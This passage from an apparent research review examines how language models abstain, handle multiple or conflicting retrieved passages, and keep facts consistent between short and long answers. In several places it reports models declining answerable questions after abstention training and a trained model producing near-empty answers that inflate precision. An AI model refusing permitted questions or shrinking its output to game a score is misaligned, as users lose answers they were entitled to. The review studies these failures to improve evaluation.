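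A separate language model checked that the older pages did not answer the 300 questions, and the researchers then read them all and removed 21 faulty candidates. They also asked models these questions without any passages to see whether the new pages had leaked into training data. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest accuracy, 19.8%. Its training data ended in June 2024, so its correct answers must be guesses based on older rules of the game. No model with an unknown cut-off did better, so the researchers found no sign of a leak, though this test could miss a small one in a model that guesses less well.

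The dates do not prevent a model from reasonably inferring an answer. For example, one kind of question asks whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools already accept. A player could make a good guess, but Thakur and colleagues still expect the model to abstain.

The "answerable" label is looser because it describes the whole wiki rather than the passages the model receives. The search program returned the passage behind the question in 91.0% of cases. Models attempted 97.3% of the answerable questions, so they must have attempted at least 6% of these questions without that passage. Some of those answers may have come from memory or another page. The benchmark measures whether the model's memory and the retrieved passages are together enough for a good reply, but not which the model used.

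The table shows averages over 40 configurations of 27 models. In the last column, the model could request up to two further searches.

| | No passages | Five passages | Further searches allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstentions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denials | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Answerable: questions attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

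A premise denial is a reply that rejects something in the question without grounds. For example, Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor provides 0 points because it isn't a recognized item. The one-passage testbed does not count such replies as a separate outcome among its five, although they were more common than correct abstentions when the models had no passages.

Five passages helped models recognize that they lacked an answer, but further searches undid part of the gain and added less than a point of accuracy. One reason may be that more text means more material that looks relevant. Thakur and colleagues varied the number of passages for eight models, and averaging their results for each model gives the following:

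| Passages | Correct abstentions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Seven of the eight models correctly abstained less often with ten passages than with one. A test with one passage would therefore make most of these models look somewhat better at abstaining than they are with ten.

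The way a question is asked also affects how often models abstain correctly. Each question in the benchmark opens with a short scenario, such as a player riding across the plains and jumping a fence. When the researchers removed the scenarios for ten models, correct abstentions rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, and all ten models improved. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search had returned at least one of the passages used to write the scenario. These passages covered a familiar subject but didn't contain the answer. The researchers removed the scenario from both the search and the prompt, so the improvement could come from better passages, a shorter question, or both. One-passage tests mostly use bare questions, which may make abstention easier than it is in ordinary use.

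### Five passages of graded quality

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) keeps the number of passages at five and changes their quality. It tests three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The models were told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, and the table shows how often they answered.

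| Condition | What fills the five places | Correct reply | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | passages marked as giving the answer | answer | 79.3% |
| Degraded | three places as above, two passages without the answer | answer | 79.0% |
| Missing | five passages without the answer | abstain | 0.3% |
| Misleading | one passage altered to give a wrong answer, four without the answer | abstain | 41.6% |

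The last two rows cover the 532 questions for which a program could make a clean alteration. Of the answers to misleading sets, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first reduced the answer rate only from 41.6% to 37.8%.

These models can tell when an answer is missing but often can't tell when it is false. An altered passage is still sufficient as Joren and colleagues define it, and the other four passages don't contradict it, so the models could detect the error only from memory. Closed-book accuracy on these questions was 12.0%. Setiawan also tried a closed-book check at run time, making the model abstain if its remembered answer differed from the one in the passages. Answers to misleading sets fell to 13.3%, but answers to supportive sets also fell, from 79.3% to 33.4%.

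The models answered 62.9% of misleading sets from Natural Questions and 20.3% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that altering one fact in a two-step question breaks its connection with the others, which makes the error easier to notice. A simpler explanation may be that the models abstained because the misleading sets contain only one of the two passages that a HotpotQA question needs.

The study grades the quality of a set of passages, but it doesn't test whether models can combine different passages. Each question from Natural Questions has only one passage marked as giving the answer, and each from HotpotQA has two, so the supportive sets fill the remaining places with copies. The models were also told to use only the passages, so the study leaves out the case where a model should answer from memory.

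### When passages disagree

Setiawan did not test passages that contradict each other, and a one-passage test can't. Suppose one passage dates the Harrow Point lamp to 1871 and another to 1874. Either passage alone is enough to answer the question, but together they don't settle the date. A good reply might report both dates, which doesn't fit any cell in the four-cell table.

Assefa and Cho (2026) gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, pairs of documents with incompatible answers in *Hidden Commitment*. Even when instructed to describe any disagreement before answering, the model did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 replies. It left the conflict unresolved in 22.4% of all replies, and in about 13% it mentioned the conflict but still favored one answer. In one example, the model was asked when the first Pokémon game came out. One document gave 1996 and the other 1989, and it replied "1989" without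 mentioning the disagreement.

The researchers found a direction in the model's hidden states that tracked which of two documents it was about to follow. Without intervention, the model used the second document in 51.5% of its answers. Pushing the hidden states one way along this direction raised the share to 74.7%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Whether the model mentioned that the documents conflicted depended on a different signal in a later layer. Strengthening that signal, together with one that discouraged one-sided answers, made the model mention the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where it previously hadn't. A model can therefore follow one of two conflicting documents without mentioning the conflict, and a correct answer doesn't show that it detected one.

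The problem affects more than one small model. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), none of the tested models reliably pointed out conflicting facts in a longer text. When the text was about 1,000 words long, nearly all replies gave one answer and left out the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages explanation, but the models still didn't mention most conflicts when the researchers removed that instruction.

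The number of passages that agree also matters. Jeripity Venkata cites research from 2022 in which models given many supporting passages almost stopped relying on memory. A one-passage test can't detect this. Four copies of one mistaken report could outweigh a single accurate document, even though the copies add no independent evidence.

To decide what a model should do when passages conflict, an evaluator needs some idea of how reliable the sources are. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If two passages disagree and seem equally reliable, neither answer is that likely to be right unless the model's memory or another source supports one of them.

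One benchmark asks each question four times, each time with a different set of facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). The sets contain the right answer, no answer, a wrong answer, or both a right and a wrong answer. Because the question stays the same, any change in the score must come from the supplied facts. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong answers per hundred questions. Methods that relied on the supplied facts scored 64 to 72 when given the right answer and −57 to −74 when given a wrong one.

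A method that always follows its sources is therefore only as good as they are. If *S*₁ is its score with right facts, *S*₀ its score with wrong ones and π the share of cases in which the facts are right, its overall score is

*S* = π*S*₁ + (1 − π)*S*₀

With *S*₁ = 70 and *S*₀ = −65, the method scores 56.5 if 90% of the sources are right but only 2.5 if 50% are. Measuring how strongly the model's memory and the supplied facts disagree doesn't help much in choosing between them. For Llama 3.1 8B given wrong facts, one such measure averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it wasn't.

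### Which one-passage findings hold with several passages

Researchers have reproduced the finding that useless passages make models withhold answers they know. Cheng and colleagues did so with up to four documents, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every retrieved document is irrelevant, models refuse questions they could have answered.

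Training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions when it is given several passages. Thakur and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained this way. With five passages, it correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Larger models answered more accurately but did not correctly abstain more often.

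The evidence on whether insufficient passages encourage wrong answers is mixed. Rashtchian and Juan reported a sharp rise in wrong answers for Gemma, while the five passages in *DECLINECRAFT* made correct abstention more than three times as common. Setiawan's models almost never answered when the evidence was missing, but they were instructed to use only the passages. The studies' questions and instructions differ too much to attribute the disagreement to the number of passages.

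Among 13 models that can either reason or answer directly, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstentions by an average of 14 percentage points when the models had no passages, much as Kirichenko and colleagues would have predicted. When the models had five passages, the average change was less than one point, because some models improved and others got worse.

Researchers have not yet adapted the full four-cell test to allow for evidence combined across passages. Sun et al. and Shin et al. sorted questions with three passages into four cells, but they gave each set a single label. Kim et al. tested contrastive decoding with abstention on one passage at a time and left the use of several passages to future work, so it is unknown whether the method would keep its advantage when the evidence is spread over several texts.

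## Why short answers do not settle what a model will say at length

Suppose a model answers "1871" every time an evaluator asks when the keepers first lit the lamp at Harrow Point. If a user then asks it for a page on the lighthouse's history, the page may still lack the right date. The model may not recall the date when the prompt asks for a whole history instead of one year, the sentences it has already written may lead it to a different date, or it may not mention the lighting at all.

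The assumption about recall is doubtful even for short questions. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it under some wordings. Asking for a page of text is a much larger change than rewording a question.

### The same facts, asked one at a time and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests part of this inference with a benchmark named SLAQ. The benchmark covers 600 topics from English Wikipedia, half from much-read pages and half from little-read ones. For each topic, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions, 3,000 in all, and one long question listing the same five points. For example, the long question on the Punic Wars asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the famous Carthaginian general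 was and what he crossed Italy with.

Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both forms without a passage, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each fact right or wrong. Most models got 30–50% of the facts right in either form, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For 73–78% of facts, depending on the model, the two answers were both right or both wrong.

That agreement is less impressive than it looks. Suppose a model gets 45% of facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones, and the two results have nothing to do with each other. They would still agree on

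0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.51

or 51% of facts. With the same accuracies and 75% agreement, 100 facts would divide as follows.

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in the short answer** | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| **Wrong in the short answer** | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

This model repeats 30 of its 45 correct short answers (67%) in the long text. A correct short answer therefore makes a correct long one much more likely, but a third of the time the long text does not repeat it.

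Grading errors probably account for some of these failures. The judge disagreed with a human grader on 8.0% of short answers and 5.2% of long ones. If those errors were independent, about 12% of facts would seem to change between right and wrong even for a perfectly consistent model. Correcting for this would lower the estimated disagreement from 25% to about 17%.

Islam and colleagues conclude from the narrow range of agreement that consistency is similar across modern models and doesn't improve with size. But models with equal agreement can differ widely in how often they repeat their correct short answers at length. The sum of a model's short-answer and long-answer accuracies ranged from 49% to 99%. If each model's two accuracies were equal and its agreement was 75%, the most accurate model would have repeated about three quarters of its correct short answers, and the least accurate about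 half.

The researchers' "most critical" finding is that a second score was negative for every model. This score counts 1 for a fact that is right in both the short and long answers, −1 for one that is wrong in both, and 0 otherwise. It always equals the short accuracy plus the long accuracy minus 1, so it adds no information about consistency and is negative whenever the two accuracies average less than 50%.

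Researchers also looked inside four small Qwen models for the components that mattered most to each answer. When a model got a fact right in both a short and a long answer, the two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. A classifier could tell these two cases apart with 76–78% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This may mean that the model retrieves a fact differently in a long answer. But a wrong answer also uses different words from the right one, which could make the components differ whatever caused the error.

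### Order, runs and length

Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests puts a growing load on the model, but they don't report a test with the questions shuffled, or the short-answer accuracy for each position. A writer working from an encyclopedia article may well begin with basic facts and move on to details. Accuracy on the first fact was also higher than most models' average on the short questions, so the opening facts were probably easier in either form.

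Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three wrong ones, it was right only 24% of the time. The researchers describe this as momentum, in which success or failure reinforces itself, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half the topics and 20% on the other half, and no fact affects the next. After four correct facts, the topic is almost certainly one of the easier ones, so the next fact has a 60% chance of being right. After three wrong ones, the chance is 24%.

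In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether early errors cause later ones. They altered a detail in the first sentence of biographies by GPT-4o, such as the date of birth, and had the model continue. Of the claims after that sentence, 91.17% were correct, compared with 90.79% when the first sentence was left unaltered. In unaltered biographies, an error made an error in the next claim slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no detectable effect beyond that. The calculation subtracts each biography's own error rate, so differences in difficulty between subjects can't explain this small effect.

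Longer biographies contained a higher share of errors, with accuracy falling from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. A 200-word section on a person's career was about equally accurate after 100 words on another subject and after 400, so the amount of preceding text was not the reason. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When they asked for 400 words on either early life or personal life, 82.49% of claims were correct, compared with 85.35% when the model wrote 200 words on each. This explanation is about which facts a model adds as the text grows, and it gives no reason to expect a model that would get the lighting date right in a short history to get it wrong in a long one.

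Nobody seems to have repeated SLAQ on models larger than 12 billion parameters. The closest evidence comes from *UNCLE* (2025), in which Yang, Zhang and colleagues paired about 4,000 long questions with more than 20,000 short ones. A long question asks the model to introduce a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease and lists the points to cover. They counted a fact as known if at least one of five short replies was correct, and they told the models to express any uncertainty. The table shows five of the ten models they tested.

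| Model | Known facts stated correctly, short | Known facts stated correctly, long | Unknown facts marked uncertain, short | Unknown facts marked uncertain, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 87.2% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4% | 96.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 85.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.2% | 81.6% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 89.7% | 78.9% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

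All ten models stated known facts correctly less often in long answers than in short ones. The drop was about 7 points for Llama 3 70B and 8 for Llama 3 8B, so greater size hardly reduced it. Part of the drop may come from the labelling, because facts were labelled as known based on the short replies, which favours the short format. Claude's small drop is also uncertain, because its other scores imply that 87% of facts counted as known in the short test but only 75% in the long one, when the labels should have been the same.

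These models are now old. In *ListQA*, a newer benchmark, some model families kept roughly the same accuracy when asked about several aspects at once, while others lost more.

### Facts left out and facts marked as uncertain

SLAQ and *UNCLE* both list the facts that an answer must include, so neither tests which facts a model would include on its own. Yang and colleagues list them because answers to an open prompt are hard to compare. If the prompt is only "Introduce the movie *The Godfather*", one model may write about the cast and another about the awards. But most requests for a long text don't list the facts to include.

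When a model can choose which facts to include, leaving one out is not evidence that it doesn't know it. A page on Harrow Point without the lighting date may come from a model that doesn't know the date, or from one that knows it but described the keepers' daily work instead. Asking for the page ten times doesn't solve the problem, because a model that knows the date may consistently favor other details. The judge in SLAQ marked omitted facts as wrong. That is reasonable when the question asked for them, but it counts failures to recall a fact together with failures to follow the instruction.

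If the user hasn't asked for a date, a model that doesn't know it may do best to leave it out. But when a short question asks for the date, the model must either answer or abstain.

Abstention is also harder to define in a long answer. A model can decline the whole request, or write the page and add that the date of the first lighting is uncertain. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses one measure that counts a long answer as accurate only if every claim is correct, and counts a complete refusal as accurate because it contains no claims. Under this measure, a model that refuses every request would score 100%, while a model that writes 20 claims per answer, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, would average about 36%.

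Other measures treat an answer without claims as a failure. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored such answers as zero. On a set of factual requests, one model's average precision, or share of claims supported by evidence, was 0.101. Excluding its answers without claims raised that figure to 0.781.

*UNCLE* avoids this problem by grading each fact as correct, incorrect or uncertain. In either format, no model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of the facts it didn't know, and eight of the ten did so less often in long answers than in short ones. Llama 3 8B stated 91.8% of all facts with certainty in both formats and marked only 0.1% as uncertain in both. When it expressed doubt about a fact, it almost always did so in only one format.

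Yang and colleagues then trained two models to express doubt. After training on short answers only, Llama 3 8B marked 38.6% of unknown facts as uncertain in short answers but only 13.4% in long ones. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 45.8% and 10.8%. Training on long answers carried over better to short ones. It raised Llama's rate to 40.7% in long answers and 71.3% in short ones, but the share of known facts the model stated correctly in long answers fell from 81.6% to 57.6%.

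*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for probes that detect false statements from a model's hidden states. On long texts, probes trained on short answers ranked a false statement above a true one about 10 percentage points less often than probes trained on long texts. On short answers, probes trained on long texts trailed those trained on short answers by less than 5 points. Short answers seem to leave out something that both models and probes need to learn in order to handle long ones.

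### Tracing each claim to the passage or to memory

If a model writes a long answer from a passage, an evaluator may also want to know where each part came from. The usual method is to split the answer into claims, each containing one piece of information, and compare every claim with the passage. Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024), in *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, did this for nine models in four steps:

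1. Take 200 Wikipedia articles and have GPT-4o split each into 50 single-fact sentences.
2. Give a model between 2 and 50 of these sentences with the request "With this information, tell me about" the topic.
3. Split the model's answer into single-fact sentences in the same way.
4. Use an entailment model to score, from 0 to 1, how far each sentence follows from the passage. Assign it to the passage if the score is above 0.5, and otherwise to memory.

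One passage described the Boeing 717 as a jet airliner with two engines and two columns of seats. GPT-4o repeated these facts and added that the plane can carry up to 117 passengers. The method attributed the added claim to memory. With passages of 30 to 50 sentences, the method attributed an average of 67% of claims to the passage and 33% to memory.

These percentages measure how much of an answer the passage supports, not how much came from it. Tao and colleagues chose Wikipedia because the models had probably trained on it, and for a sample of topics they found that answers written without a passage closely resembled the text of the passages. A model could therefore have remembered many of the claims that the method assigned to the passage. Each claim has the same ambiguity as a correct short answer to a question the model could already answer without the passage.

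The "memory" label has the opposite problem, because it covers every claim the passage doesn't support. Suppose a passage says that the keepers first lit the lamp in 1871. If a model misreads it and writes "1868", the method counts the mistake as memory, along with anything the model invents. Tao and colleagues checked the accuracy of these claims separately, but that check can't show whether a false claim is a false memory, a misreading or a guess. The method can also label a correct inference from the passage as "memory" if the entailment model misses it. Neither label is right for a claim that needs one fact from the passage and another from memory, such as the birthplace of the director of *The Keeper's Year*.

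Some of the 33% probably came from memory. When the researchers told models to use only the passage, nearly all the claims followed from it. The models also added little to a 50-sentence passage about an event that was probably too recent for their training data, though this was a single topic. These results suggest that the 67% to 33% split depends on the instruction and on what the model knows.

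Splitting an answer into claims can also introduce errors. GPT-4o turned a sentence about Denmark losing Norway after the Napoleonic Wars into the claim that Norway had been on the losing side. Tao and colleagues found such mistakes in only 12 of the 1,000 sentences they checked. But when Amatya and colleagues ran a different program twice on the same answer, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

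Scores also depended heavily on the evidence. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for models that wrote long answers, because a true claim that the source doesn't support counts as false. Removing claims irrelevant to the request lowered precision from the original score by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on other factual requests. In a check of 300 claims, the program agreed with the human verdict on 84%. Where both human graders agreed, the program was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

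To determine more reliably where a claim came from, an evaluator could turn the claim into a short question and ask the model that question without the passage. At ten replies per claim, an answer with 30 claims would require 300 extra replies.

### The case for short questions

Long answers are hard to score, which is a strong argument for short ones. For the SimpleQA benchmark, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,326 questions, each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. They read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the automatic grader on only two. Even so, they estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) later removed erroneous and ambiguous ones. The replies were easy to grade because of the choice of questions as well as the shortness of the answers. When Amatya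 and colleagues used a different judge to regrade short answers to another benchmark, TruthfulQA, up to a third of the grades changed.

Wei and colleagues left open whether good short answers predict good long ones. A defender of short tests can still argue that failing a question in isolation is informative. In the illustration with 100 facts, the model missed 55 in short answers. At length, it got 10 of those 55 right (18%), compared with 67% of the other 45. Some of the 10 may be grading errors, but a longer text can also help a model recall a fact, as thinking before answering does.

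Short questions can also improve long answers. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B draft a biography, write questions to check its claims, answer each one separately and revise the draft. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The average biography therefore had about nine supported facts before and after revision, while unsupported ones fell from about seven to three or four. The model could evidently identify many of its own errors when it checked claims one at a time. It did less well when its draft was in the context as it answered, probably because it tended to repeat what it had written.

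A more striking comparison in the same paper overstates the advantage of short questions. When the model was asked to list people of some profession born in a given city, only 17% of the names it gave were correct. When asked where each person was born, it answered correctly about 70% of the time. But naming politicians born in Boston is a different task from saying where a particular politician was born, and models often recall a fact in only one direction.

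The defence is weakest for abstention. After training on short answers, Llama 3 8B marked unknown facts as uncertain nearly three times as often in short answers as in long ones, so its short-answer rate would have poorly predicted its long-answer rate. Training on short answers can also change how a model writes. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with their reconstruction of *FAITH*, a method from Dong and colleagues that rewards brief answers that match a reference. When asked for a biography, the trained model made an average of 0.6 claims, down from 27.6. It had the highest precision of the models they compared because it usually wrote a single sentence.
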